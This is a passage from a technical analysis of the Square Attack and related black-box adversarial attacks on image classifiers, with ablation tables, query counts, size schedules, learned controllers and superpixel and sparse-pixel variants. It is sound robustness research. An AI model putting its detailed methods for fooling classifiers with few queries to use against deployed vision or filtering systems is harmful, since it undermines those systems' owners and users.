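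Where the proposition does apply, it gives squares only a slight advantage over moderately elongated rectangles. A 7-pixel filter fits entirely inside a 50 by 50 square at 1,936 positions and inside a 25 by 100 rectangle at 1,786, or 8% fewer. With a 3-pixel filter, the difference is 2%. (ResNet-50 moves its filters two pixels at a time, so it uses only about a quarter of these positions, but this affects both shapes equally.) If the number of positions were the main reason for the attack's success, these rectangles should work almost as well as squares.

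Meunier and colleagues' experiments with tiled noise give another reason to doubt that first-layer filters determine which blocks work best. They varied the number of tiles in a single random perturbation and measured how often it fooled VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception v3. The best number of tiles was the same for all three networks at every noise strength tested. VGG-16 and ResNet-50 take images of the same size, so their best tiles also had the same width in pixels, even though ResNet-50's first filters are more than twice as wide as VGG-16's.

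Inception v3 resisted tiled noise better than the other two networks. Meunier and colleagues speculate that this may be because it has parallel filters of different sizes, some of which may be less sensitive to a given tile. If so, the relevant filters are deeper in the network, because Inception v3 combines different filter sizes only after several ordinary layers.

### Why one sign per channel

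The argument for the colouring rests on the inner product between the update and the gradient, which Proposition 2 requires to be large. It doesn't depend on any particular layer. Suppose that in one channel the gradient equals 1 throughout a block of $h$ by $h$ pixels, and that a square covers exactly this block. If the square has one sign throughout, all the contributions add up and the inner product is $2\epsilon h^2$ in absolute value. If every pixel has its own random sign, most contributions cancel, and the typical (root-mean-square) size is $2\epsilon h$. With $h=50$, the first value is $5{,}000\epsilon$ and the second is $100\epsilon$, so the first is 50 times as large. Half of the constant-sign squares move the loss the wrong way, but the attack discards those.

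Andriushchenko and colleagues extend this to gradients made up of blocks in which the sign is constant but the size varies. For constant-sign squares, the average inner product is then proportional to the sum of the absolute slopes. For independent signs, it depends on the square root of the sum of the squared slopes, which can be much smaller. The gap is widest when the gradient is evenly spread and disappears when the gradient is confined to one pixel. They call the analysis a heuristic. It assumes that each square coincides with one of the blocks, but the attack places squares anywhere.

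It is easy to drop the blocks altogether. Write $v_i$ for the slopes inside a square in one channel. The mean squared inner products are

$$4\epsilon^2\Big(\sum_iv_i^2+\sum_{i\ne j}v_iv_j\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad4\epsilon^2\sum_iv_i^2$$

for constant and independent signs respectively. They differ only in the products of slopes at different pixels. Constant signs have the larger effect whenever these products are positive on average. If the average correlation between two pixels in the square is $\rho$, the typical effect is larger by a factor of

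$$\sqrt{1+(h^2-1)\rho}.$$

At side 50, a correlation of only 0.01 makes constant signs about five times as effective, though the full factor of 50 requires perfect agreement. If the slopes tend to cancel, constant signs do worse, and the checkerboard from the convergence analysis is the extreme case.

### How far neighbouring gradients agree

This factor is related to the cosine similarity that Ilyas and colleagues reported between gradients and their tile averages. The cosine is 1 if the gradient is constant within each tile. Let $c$ be this cosine for tiles of width $h$. The tile averages then retain a share $c^2$ of the gradient's squared norm, so constant signs on those tiles are $ch$ times as effective as independent ones. In a gradient without structure, $c$ would be about $1/h$ and there would be no gain. For tiles 6 pixels wide, the size that Ilyas and colleagues used in their own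 attack, $1/h$ is about 0.17, and even a cosine of 0.5 would make constant signs 3 times as effective.

Sahu, Shukla and Kolter (2020), in *Gaussian MRF Covariance Modeling for Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, measured the correlation more directly. They computed true gradients for 50 ImageNet images on VGG-16 and 100 MNIST images on a small network. Within windows 9 pixels wide, they found that the gradient values of nearby pixels were substantially correlated in both cases. They nevertheless regard constant square regions as a rather ad hoc way to use this correlation. Their own attack fits a statistical model of the correlations between neighbouring pixels and uses it to estimate the gradient.

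The range of the correlation matters as much as its strength. If the correlation averaged 0.3 over the other 80 pixels of a 9 by 9 window and were zero outside it, the advantage of constant signs would level off at a factor of about 5, however large the square. A factor of 50 is therefore the best case for a square of side 50, and real gradients probably give much less.

Neighbouring slopes can also disagree because of the way many networks shrink the image, either by moving filters several pixels at a time (striding) or by keeping only the largest value in each small block (max-pooling). *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example with a 2 by 2 filter that moves two pixels at a time. Three of its weights are 1 and the fourth is −1, so the gradient has three plus signs and one minus sign in every 2 by 2 block. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, found similar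 checkerboard-like patterns in the gradients of ResNet-50 and VGG-16. In ResNet-50, the high-frequency part of the gradient rose sharply at each max-pooling step, even when the network was untrained. Replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced this high-frequency part.

These patterns weaken the argument less than one might expect. In the 2 by 2 example, half of the slopes' total magnitude remains when they are summed over a constant-sign square of even side. At side 50, the inner product is still $2{,}500\epsilon$, compared with $100\epsilon$ for independent signs. Constant-sign squares would be ineffective only against a pattern whose positive and negative slopes nearly cancel in every square.

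Muzellec and colleagues also tested how much the gradient's fine detail helps predict the network's output. They perturbed images and compared the actual output with a prediction from the gradient, first using the full gradient and then removing its high frequencies. Removing them barely increased the error, whereas replacing the gradient with zeros, noise or a shuffled copy increased it much more. The smooth part of the gradient, which a constant-sign square can exploit, thus seems to contain most of the information useful for predicting how the output responds to real changes in the image.

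### What the stripes do to the gap

The factor of 50 also ignores clipping. Because a clipped square replaces the old perturbation, its effect is the difference between the new pattern and the old one. At the start of the attack, the old pattern consists of vertical stripes, and these have a large inner product with a constant gradient of their own, because each stripe keeps one sign over the full height of the square. For a gradient of 1 throughout the square, the typical effects after clipping are

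$$\epsilon\sqrt{h^4+h^3}\quad\text{and}\quad\epsilon\sqrt{h^2+h^3}$$

for constant and independent signs. In both, the $h^3$ comes from removing the stripes. At side 50, this gives about $2{,}525\epsilon$ and $357\epsilon$, so the gap is about 7 even with perfect agreement between neighbouring slopes. Most of the effect of an independent-sign square at this stage comes from erasing stripes.

### Shape again

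The correlation argument also applies to shape, without reference to filters. If a region has one sign throughout, its effect depends on the products of slopes for every pair of pixels in it. When the correlation falls with distance, these products are largest when the pixels are close together. Squares should then do better than scattered pixels or long thin strips, and a disc should do very slightly better than a square if the correlation falls equally fast in every direction.

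This explanation covers more of the network than Proposition 3 does, because the gradient reflects all the layers. But it fails for independent signs. As in the convergence proof, these typically have the same effect in squares as in scattered pixels (edge effects and stripes aside), yet squares still needed far fewer queries. Something other than agreement between neighbouring slopes must account for that difference. Two possible reasons are that a square concentrates the change on fewer filter outputs and that a compact patch of noise breaks up the stripes.

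## Experiments that change one part at a time

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested their design with an ablation study, an experiment that replaces parts of a method one at a time to see how much worse it gets. They attacked a normally trained ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries. All ten variants had a failure rate of 0.0%, so they differ only in how many queries they needed:

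| Region changed | Random signs | Starting pattern | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | One per pixel and channel | Vertical stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | One per pixel and channel | Noise | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered pixels | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | One per pixel and channel | Vertical stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for all channels | Vertical stripes | 129 | 18 |
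| Rectangle | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Random squares | 90 | 20 |
| Square | One per channel | Horizontal stripes | 83 | 18 |
| Square | One per channel | Vertical stripes | 73 | 11 |

The last row is the published attack. A scattered update changes as many pixels as a square update but picks them at random from the whole image.

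The median of 11 queries means that the attack succeeds on about half the images using only the stripes and the first ten squares, which are all 50 pixels wide. The ablation therefore mostly tests large squares and provides little evidence about the small ones that come later.

### Shape and signs

Four of the rows differ only in shape and signs. Their average queries are:

| | Independent signs | One sign per channel |
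|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 401 | 339 |
| Square | 153 | 73 |

Changing squares instead of scattered pixels cuts the average number of queries by a factor of 2.6 when the signs are independent and 4.6 when each channel has one sign. Using one sign per channel reduces the average by 52% for squares but only 15% for scattered pixels, where the median does not improve. The correlation argument predicts this pattern. Slopes at neighbouring pixels tend to agree, while those at distant pixels mostly don't, so a shared sign helps much more when the pixels are close together.

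The drop from 401 to 153 is harder to explain, because with independent signs the shape should hardly matter to first order. Squares may do better because they concentrate their change on fewer filter outputs, or because a compact patch of noise breaks up the stripes. The ablation can't separate these explanations, since both variants started from stripes. The table has no row for independent-sign squares that started from noise, where there would have been no stripes to break up.

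Independent-sign squares are also the updates that the convergence proof covers. Andriushchenko and colleagues correctly say that this variant already beats the previous best attacks in success rate and median queries, but its average is worse. It averaged 153 queries, against 129 on the same network for SignHunter, the closest rival on that measure. Its median was 15, against SignHunter's 39, so it was faster on easy images and presumably slower on hard ones. The two success rates differed by about one image in a thousand.

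When all three channels share one sign, a square can only make the image lighter or darker, and the average number of queries rises from 73 to 129. This fits the earlier point about colour filters in the first layer, which may not respond when all three channels rise together. Wasted queries may also contribute, since with only two colours to draw from, a new square is more likely to repeat the colour already there.

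### The starting pattern

Starting from vertical stripes instead of noise saves 18 queries on average and 15 at the median. Because the two savings are so similar, the stripes seem to give a head start of 15 to 20 queries, which matters a lot for an image that needs 11 queries and very little for one that needs 2,000. The same pattern is clearer in the scattered-pixel rows, where stripes reduce the median from 132 to 48 but slightly raise the average. On VGG-16, the published attack had a median of one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half the images.

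The attack needed 83 queries on average when it started from horizontal stripes, about halfway between the averages for vertical stripes and noise. About half the benefit of vertical stripes therefore seems to come from having stripes at all, and the rest from their direction. Horizontal stripes are the same pattern turned by 90 degrees, so the network must respond differently to the two directions, which is possible for a network trained on upright photographs. Starting from randomly placed squares did no better on average than starting from noise.

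### Rectangles of random area

The rectangles (93 queries) differed from the squares (73 queries) in area as well as shape, so comparing them does not test shape alone. Andriushchenko and colleagues made each rectangle by multiplying the square's width and height by independent factors drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The area matches the square's on average but varies widely. If we ignore the limits of the image, half the rectangles cover less than 40% of the square's area, nearly a quarter cover less than a tenth of it, and 14% cover more than twice as much. In half of them, the long side is at least three times the short side.

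Rectangles with a fixed area would have isolated the effect of shape, and so would squares whose area varied as the rectangles' did. Some or all of the 20-query gap could instead come from using the wrong size much of the time. The count of filter positions gives some reason to suspect this, because even a rectangle four times as long as it is wide is only 2% to 8% behind a square on that count.

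The comparison with scattered pixels is much more reliable, because the number of pixels is the same and the gap is far larger. The ablation is therefore strong evidence for using compact regions, but only weak evidence that they should be exact squares.

### Sensitivity to p and to chance

Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the L-infinity attack with ten values of $p$ between 0.0125 and 0.4, which made the first squares between 25 and 142 pixels wide. The failure rate stayed at 0.0%, the average number of queries below 140 and the median below 20. A poor choice of $p$ therefore requires at most about twice as many queries. This matters because an attacker can't tune $p$ on an unknown network without using queries. An average just below 140 would be worse than SignHunter's 129, although Andriushchenko and colleagues say that every value gave state-of-the-art efficiency.

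Every variant in the ablation used $p=0.05$, apparently because that value worked best for the published attack. Scattered pixels or rectangles might have done better with another value, so the table may somewhat overstate their disadvantage, but the choice of $p$ seems unlikely to explain a factor of four.

To measure the role of chance, Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the published attacks with ten random seeds. The numbers after the plus-minus signs are standard deviations:

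| Network and budget | Images that survive | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, L-infinity 0.05 | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 72 ± 2 | 11 ± 1 |
| ResNet-50, L2 5 | 0.6% ± 0.1 | 638 ± 12 | 163 ± 8 |
| Adversarially trained MNIST network, L-infinity 0.3 | 87.0% ± 0.1 | 299 ± 47 | 52 ± 7 |
| Adversarially trained MNIST network, L2 2 | 16.0% ± 1.4 | 1,454 ± 71 | 742 ± 78 |

(For ResNet-50, the survivors are a share of the images it classified correctly, and for MNIST a share of all images.)

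If the other variants' average query counts vary from seed to seed about as much as the published attack's, even the ten-query gap between vertical and horizontal stripes is too large to be due to chance. On the MNIST network, the L-infinity attack's average varies by about 16% between seeds, so small differences in query counts there are little evidence of a real difference.

These deviations measure only the randomness of the attack, not the effect of which images were chosen. That effect can be larger because a few hard images have a large influence on the average. ResNet-50 classifies roughly 750 of 1,000 ImageNet images correctly. If ten of those needed 3,000 queries each, they would add 40 queries to the average. This is a problem for comparisons between papers, but much less so for comparisons within the ablation, as long as all variants attack the same images.

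### The L2 ablation

For the L2 attack, Andriushchenko and colleagues used the same network with a budget of 5 and $p=0.1$. Failure rates differ here, and the reported averages leave failures out, so a variant can look faster by giving up on the hardest images. The last column corrects for this by counting each failure as 10,000 queries:

| Update | Starting pattern | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries | Average with failures |
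|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two peaks, random sign at every pixel | Grid of the same pattern | 3.3% | 1,050 | 324 | 1,345 |
| One peak | Grid of the same pattern | 0.7% | 650 | 171 | 715 |
| Two peaks | Gaussian noise | 0.4% | 696 | 189 | 733 |
| Two peaks | Random signs, equal size | 0.8% | 660 | 187 | 735 |
| Two peaks | Vertical stripes | 0.8% | 655 | 186 | 730 |
| Two peaks | Grid of the same pattern | 0.7% | 616 | 170 | 682 |

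The clear result, in the first row, is that giving every pixel of the pattern its own sign nearly doubles the corrected average. Agreement between neighbouring pixels therefore matters under both norms.

The other differences are much smaller. The published version averaged 616 queries in the table's run but 638 over ten seeds, so that run was fairly lucky. The single-peaked update needed 650, only one standard deviation above 638. The evidence for using two peaks of opposite sign, the most elaborate part of the L2 design, is therefore weak. So is the evidence for the starting grid over stripes or random signs. Only Gaussian noise is clearly slower. It also failed least often, but the few extra images it solved account for at most about 30 of its 80 additional queries.

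The L2 attack was about as insensitive to $p$ as the L-infinity attack. Every value from 0.05 to 0.4 gave similar results, and only the two smallest, 0.0125 and 0.025, were slightly worse.

### Several squares per step

Wang (2022), in *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis*, tried adding several random squares before each query. The idea came from neural network training, where averaging over a batch of examples makes each step more reliable. The average number of queries rose on all three networks:

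| Squares per query | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 218 | 78 | 32 |
| 2 | 225 | 84 | 32 |
| 4 | 253 | 102 | 36 |
| 8 | 345 | 139 | 53 |
| 16 | 431 | 194 | 78 |

The analogy with batches fails at the acceptance step. A training batch averages several measurements, but the attacker gets only one measurement for the whole bundle of squares and has to keep or discard them all together, so one harmful square can make the attacker discard several good ones.

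However, more squares also cover more of the image. If each of the first squares covers 5%, eight cover about a third of the image and sixteen cover more than half, allowing for overlap. A single square with $p=0.4$ covers a similar area to eight squares with $p=0.05$, and it needed fewer than 140 queries in the test by Andriushchenko and colleagues. Wang's eight squares needed 139. The extra area alone might therefore explain much of the need for extra queries. Testing only the effect of the number of squares would require dividing a fixed area among them. The scattered-pixel variant does this in the extreme, with about 2,500 one-pixel squares that share a sign in each channel, and it needed 339 queries.

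### Squares with a different optimiser

In the September 2026 version of their paper, Roith and colleagues kept the squares but changed the search method. They attacked the same three ImageNet networks with the same budget and query limit. In their main setup, a perturbation consists of 50 squares on top of a fixed pattern of vertical stripes. Each square has a side length and two coordinates, so the optimiser has 150 numbers to adjust. The colours are random and stay fixed. The program adds the squares to the stripes and clips the sum to the budget.

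One of the optimisers was natural evolution strategies (NES), which estimates a gradient from random probes. Another was consensus-based optimization (CBO), which moves a cloud of candidates, called particles, towards a weighted average of their positions:

$$c=\frac{\sum_n x^{(n)}e^{-\alpha f(x^{(n)})}}{\sum_n e^{-\alpha f(x^{(n)})}}.$$

Here $x^{(n)}$ is the position of particle $n$ and $f$ is the loss. Particles with a low loss get more weight, and a large $\alpha$ puts nearly all the weight on the best one. Each particle drifts towards $c$ and also receives random noise, which is stronger the further the particle is from $c$.

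Roith and colleagues then tried a version of CBO without the 150 numbers. Each of its ten particles is a whole perturbed image, and the noise is a random square that follows the Square Attack's own rules for drawing squares and shrinking them. These are the results for ResNet-50:

| Method | Failure rate | Average queries, successes only | Average queries, all runs | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
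| NES, 50 squares | 17.2% | 2,700 | 3,946 | 3,239 |
| CBO, 50 squares | 9.5% | 293 | 1,214 | 10 |
| CBO, square noise | 0.0% | 96 | 96 | 10 |
| Square Attack | 0.0% | 73 | 73 | 11 |

Replacing the keep-or-discard rule with a weighted average of ten images makes the Square Attack only slightly less efficient, as long as the proposals stay the same. Replacing the proposals reduces its efficiency much more. This suggests that the attack's efficiency comes mostly from how it draws squares, and that several different search rules could be used with them.

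The poor results with 50 squares don't show that gradient estimation is bad at placing squares, because this setup is restrictive in other ways. The attack can't recolour a square, and squares can hide one another after clipping. NES's default probes are also very small, with a standard deviation of 0.001 of the image width, or about a fifth of a pixel. As a result, most edges of most squares don't move at all, and the estimated gradient depends on thin strips of pixels along the few edges that do.

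The gap between 96 and 73 is also less exact than it looks, because Roith and colleagues took the Square Attack's figures from the 2020 paper instead of running the attack on their own images. When Wang re-ran the attack, it needed 78 queries on ResNet-50 and 217 on Inception v3, where the 2020 paper reported 197. CBO with square noise needed 227 on Inception v3, close to Wang's 217, but it failed on 1.2% of the images, compared with about 0.4% in Wang's run.

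Averaging might not work well with squares, because the average of two images with different squares contains paler squares that no longer use the full budget. Roith and colleagues found that larger values of $\alpha$ gave a lower loss, and they chose their settings accordingly. With a large $\alpha$, CBO nearly picks the best of its ten images, which is close to what the Square Attack does with two. When Roith and colleagues turned off the drift towards $c$ in 50 attacks on Inception v3, the attack got slower. But without the drift, the particles keep every square they receive, good or bad. The test therefore shows that some selection is better than none, but not whether averaging is better than keeping or discarding each square.

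Changing the noise also helped CBO when Roith and colleagues built the perturbation from cosine waves, with an L2 budget of 3. Against ResNet-50, CBO succeeded on 33.7% of images with ordinary noise, which changes all the waves at once, and on 77.0% with noise that changes one wave at a time. NES reached 91.8% with ordinary noise, so changing one component at a time isn't always necessary, but it seems to suit methods that move by trial and selection.

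The acceptance rule itself can also change while everything else stays the same. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) includes three such variants of the Square Attack, built to test a defence that acts while the attack is running. One reverses the direction of the search when it stalls, and another accepts a worse image half the time. The third uses simulated annealing, which accepts a worse image with probability

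$$\exp\left(-\frac{L_{\text{new}}-L}{\text{temperature}}\right).$$

The temperature starts at 25 and falls by 0.3% per step. At first, a square that raises the loss by 1 has a 96% chance of being accepted, and after 1,000 steps the chance is still about 45%. These rules make sense only if the scores are misleading. On an undefended network, where the attack succeeds on half the images within 11 queries, the search would accept almost any square during the part that matters most.

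### Learned sizes and colours

Yatsura and colleagues call their version Meta Square Attack. It replaces the size schedule and the uniform choice of colour with two small neural networks, called controllers, and keeps everything else the same.

The size controller has two hidden layers of ten units each, which comes to about 150 parameters. It receives the number of queries so far and a running success rate,

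$$R_t=\gamma R_{t-1}+(1-\gamma)\,\frac{r_t}{0.25},$$

where $r_t$ is 1 if the last square lowered the loss and 0 otherwise. The constant $\gamma$ determines how fast old results fade. If a quarter of the squares succeed, $R_t$ stays near 1. The output is a side length between one pixel and the maximum.

The colour controller keeps a separate success rate for each of the eight colours. A small network computes a score for each colour from its success rate and the query count, and the scores determine how often the attack draws each colour. Every colour keeps a minimum probability, so a few bad results can't permanently eliminate it.

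Yatsura and colleagues trained both controllers by gradient descent on a single network, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 whose weights they knew. They used 1,000 images and attacks of 1,000 queries. The gradient runs from the loss back through the network and the square to the controller. Rounding widths to whole numbers would block it, because a tiny change in the controller's output usually leaves the rounded width unchanged. They therefore allowed fractional widths during training by blending the new colour into a one-pixel border. For example, a square of width 4 gets a solid core of 3 by 3 pixels, twelve border pixels at half strength and four corner pixels at a quarter. The total is $9+6+1=16$, the area of a 4 by 4 square.

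The training is also greedy. It credits each choice of size or colour only with the improvement at that step, because gradients through hundreds of steps would be too noisy to use. A square that helps only in combination with later ones therefore gets no credit. Like the original attack, the trained controllers need only the scores.

On 16 other adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, Yatsura and colleagues compared the result with both hand-made schedules, the published one and AutoAttack's. The table gives the reduction in robust accuracy, in percentage points, relative to whichever hand-made schedule did better:

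| Query limit | Mean | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.29 | 3.1 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.87 | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| 2,500 | 1.63 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 | −0.1 | 1.0 |

The controllers also worked on ImageNet without further training. With 500 queries on the undefended ResNet-50, the published attack left 8.8% robust accuracy and the learned version left 2.9%. The learned version fell behind only on Inception v3, where it was ahead at 500 and 1,000 queries but slightly worse at 2,500 (2.6% against 2.3%) and 5,000 (1.3% against 1.0%). Each of those gaps is three images in a thousand, which could easily be chance.

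Targeted attacks gained far more. With 5,000 queries on ResNet-50, robust accuracy fell from 34.4% to 12.1%. Andriushchenko and colleagues had used a small starting value for targeted attacks, $p=0.01$, in runs of up to 100,000 queries. That value may simply be a poor choice for runs of only 5,000.

For one of the CIFAR-10 networks, Yatsura and colleagues separated the two controllers. The numbers are robust accuracies in per cent, so lower is better for the attacker:

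| Sizes | Colours | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published schedule | Uniform | 80.6 | 76.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Published schedule | Learned | 81.0 | 76.4 | 69.9 | 67.2 |
| Learned | Uniform | 76.9 | 73.7 | 69.8 | 67.6 |
| Learned | Learned | 76.9 | 73.4 | 69.0 | 67.2 |

In short attacks, nearly all the gain comes from the learned sizes. By 5,000 queries they no longer help, and the small remaining gain comes from the colours. This makes sense because the colour controller needs many trials of each colour to identify the ones that work.

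On another of these networks, the colour controller came to draw black and white squares, which lower or raise all three channels together, about 18% of the time each, compared with 12.5% under a uniform choice. It drew blue and yellow about as often as before, and the other four colours less. The controller favours no colour by design, so this reflects what worked on that network. The other six colours are still useful. They account for nearly two thirds of the squares, and in the ablation on the undefended ResNet-50, an attack restricted to black and white needed 77% more queries.

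### The fixed schedule

The learned sizes help most in short attacks because the published schedule shrinks its squares too quickly in them. With a limit of 500 queries, it compresses all eight halvings to fit. On CIFAR-10, starting from $p=0.3$, its squares are at most 4 pixels wide from query 50 on and a single pixel wide for the last hundred queries. AutoAttack's schedule isn't compressed, so its squares are still 10 pixels wide after 500 queries. At 500 queries, AutoAttack's schedule did better than the published one on all 16 networks. At 5,000 it did worse on all 16, presumably because there was time for fine detail but its squares had stayed large for too long.

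The learned controller avoids this dilemma because it measures time against a fixed 5,000 queries, whatever the query limit. It therefore behaves the same way in the first 500 queries of short and long attacks, and the attacker doesn't need to know the limit in advance.

The controller also adjusts the square size in response to the success rate. When Yatsura and colleagues fed it constant artificial success rates, the squares shrank more slowly if the rate was high. This is sensible, since large squares that still work are worth keeping. In a second artificial test, squares up to a threshold size succeeded 40% of the time and larger ones 10%. The controller tracked this threshold reasonably well, even when it changed in ways unlike anything in training.

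It is still unclear how much of the gain comes from this feedback. The controller differs from the hand-made schedules in its typical curve and in its ability to adjust that curve for each image. Testing a controller that received only the query count would separate these two effects, but Yatsura and colleagues don't report such a test. If that controller did equally well, it would suggest that the published curve was wrong for short attacks and that a better fixed curve would be enough.

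Changing the halving points by hand had only modest effects with 10,000 queries. Wang compared three lists of nine halving points (including one at query 500 that the original paper doesn't have, in the list Wang treats as the original):

| Halving points | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 | 218 | 78 | 32 |
| 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 3,000, 6,000 | 272 | 92 | 34 |
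| 5, 40, 150, 400, 800, 1,600, 2,500, 4,500, 8,000 | 236 | 74 | 31 |

The second list shrinks the squares to 13 pixels by query 100, compared with 25 in the first list, and is slower on all three networks. The third is slightly faster than the first on two networks and slower on the other. Wang concludes that the original schedule is certainly not optimal but that there is little to gain by changing it. The gain does seem small for undefended networks, since most of them are fooled before the later halvings. But the claim that the schedule is not optimal rests on a difference of four queries on ResNet-50 and one on VGG-16, and two runs on ResNet-50 with different seeds might differ by four queries.

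No single schedule suits every network either. On two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, AutoAttack's larger squares did better than the published schedule at every limit from 500 to 5,000 queries, the reverse of the CIFAR-10 result at 5,000. The published $p=0.05$ comes from tests on an undefended ResNet-50, and robust networks may need larger squares. Learning the schedule doesn't fully solve this problem. When Yatsura and colleagues used the size controller from the L-infinity attack in the L2 attack, with uniform colours, it did slightly worse than AutoAttack's schedule on all five networks at 5,000 queries, so they had to train a new controller for the L2 norm.

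So the attack needs squares that start large and get smaller. The exact halving points matter little when queries are plentiful and the network is undefended, but they matter a good deal when queries are scarce, and the published rule of compressing the whole schedule is then a mistake. Yatsura and colleagues suggest also learning the position and shape of the changed regions, and *Superpixel Attack* (2025) has since taken its regions from the image itself. The Square Attack and its learned version still place every square without regard to where earlier ones succeeded.

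## Other region shapes and other networks

The Square Attack chooses its squares without using the picture, so a square is as likely to straddle the outline of a dog as to fit inside it. *Superpixel Attack*, a September 2023 preprint by Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, uses the picture to determine the regions.

### Regions that follow the picture

A superpixel is a group of nearby pixels with similar colours. The attack computes its superpixels with a standard algorithm called SLIC, which spreads centres evenly over the image and assigns each pixel to the centre with the lowest value of

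$$k_{\text{colour}}+\alpha\,k_{\text{space}}.$$

Here $k_{\text{colour}}$ is the difference in colour between the pixel and the centre, and $k_{\text{space}}$ is the distance between them in the image. If $\alpha$ is 1,000, distance outweighs colour and the regions form a grid of equal squares. If $\alpha$ is small, the regions follow the colours and can have ragged outlines.

Oe and colleagues used two measures to describe the regions. The compactness of a region $s$ is

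$$Q(s)=\frac{4\pi|s|}{|R(s)|^2},$$

where $|s|$ is its number of pixels and $|R(s)|$ the length of its boundary. A circle scores 1, a large square about 0.79, and a large rectangle four times as long as it is wide about 0.50. The colour measure is the average over all regions of

$$\frac{1}{|s|}\sqrt{\sum_{p\in s}\|I(p)-\mu(s)\|^2},$$

where $I(p)$ is the colour of pixel $p$ and $\mu(s)$ the region's average colour.

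They built regions with ten values of $\alpha$ between −1,000 and 1,000, with and without a rule that each region must be connected. They then used each set of regions to attack an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on 5,000 ImageNet images, with 500 queries per image and an L-infinity budget of 4/255, less than a third of the usual 0.05. The attack succeeded most often when the regions were compact and even in colour.

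The correlation argument may explain this. Neighbouring slopes may well stop agreeing at the edge of an object, so a region that ends at the same edge would contain fewer pixels that need the opposite sign.

This experiment tests the regions fairly cleanly, because the search rule stayed the same throughout. But it covers one network and one random seed, and the colour measure also depends on size. If the colours in a region typically differ from their average by $\sigma$, the region scores $\sigma/\sqrt{|s|}$. With a $\sigma$ of 10, a region of 2,500 pixels scores 0.2 and one of 25 pixels scores 2. A set with many small fragments therefore scores high even if its colours are no more varied, so some of the apparent effect of colour could be an effect of size.

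### Superpixels against squares

The full attack differs from the Square Attack in more than its regions. It starts by lowering every value in the image by $\epsilon$. For each query, it picks one superpixel and one colour channel and reverses the sign of the perturbation there. It keeps the change unless the loss gets worse. Once it has tried every superpixel in every channel, it computes a new set with four times as many. The sets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 superpixels take 12, 48, 192 and 768 queries, so a run of 1,000 queries ends just before finishing the set of 256. Those 256 superpixels average 196 pixels each, the area of a square 14 pixels wide.

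Oe and colleagues compared this attack with four others on 19 ImageNet networks, 18 of them adversarially trained. These are some of the success rates after 1,000 queries, in per cent. The fixed grid is the attack by Moon and colleagues, which also changes squares but only those on a grid:

| Network | Training | Fixed grid | Square Attack | Superpixel Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 72.0 | 84.6 | 87.3 |
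| ResNet-50 (Salman) | Adversarial | 47.0 | 46.7 | 50.2 |
| ResNet-18 (Salman) | Adversarial | 58.6 | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| WideResNet-50-2 (Salman) | Adversarial | 42.9 | 42.2 | 44.9 |
| XCiT-S12, a transformer | Adversarial | 37.4 | 36.5 | 39.7 |

Superpixel Attack beat the best competing attack on all 19 networks, by 2.10 percentage points on average. It beat the Square Attack by 2.6 points on average.

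These rates include images that the network got wrong before the attack began, which makes the gain look smaller than it is. If a network misclassifies 35% of the images from the start, a success rate of 47% would mean that the attack fooled it on 12 of the remaining 65 images in every hundred, and a rate of 50% would mean 15. The three-point gain would then be a 25% increase in successful attacks.

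It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the shape of the regions, because Superpixel Attack also changes one channel at a time, never repeats a region within a set, and uses larger regions late in the run. Under the published schedule for 1,000 queries, the Square Attack's squares are at most 9 pixels wide after query 200. Yatsura and colleagues found that larger squares worked better on two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, so a better schedule might reduce the gap.

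On the 18 adversarially trained networks, the fixed grid did better than the Square Attack on 16, tied on one and lost on one, with an average lead of about half a point. These results show no sign of the advantage that Andriushchenko and colleagues thought their attack gained by placing squares freely. On the ordinary ResNet-50, the fixed grid lost by 12.6 points. The stripes may explain part of that loss, because ordinary networks are sensitive to them and the fixed grid was already 13.6 points behind after 100 queries. But the two attacks also use different search rules, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of free placement.

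Overall, the results favour compact regions, not squares in particular. Squares are a convenient choice when the attacker has no better way to guess which pixels belong together, but an attacker who uses the image itself seems able to guess slightly better.

### When single pixels work better

An L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every pixel, so one proposal can repaint 2,500 of them with a single query. A limit on the number of changed pixels can rule out that proposal. For this setting, *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) keeps random search but replaces the squares.

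In the version for pixels, the attacker may change at most $k$ pixels but may give them any colour. The search works as follows:

1. Choose $k$ pixels at random. Set each of their colour channels to 0 or 1 at random, which gives eight possible colours.
2. Restore some of these pixels to their original colours, and choose the same number of unchanged pixels to replace them.
3. Give the new pixels random colours from the same eight.
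4. Keep the new image if the loss has fallen, and otherwise return to the old one. Repeat from step 2.

The share of pixels that the search swaps shrinks on a fixed schedule, much like the side length of the squares. The swap resembles the L2 attack, which also has to remove perturbation from one place to add it in another.

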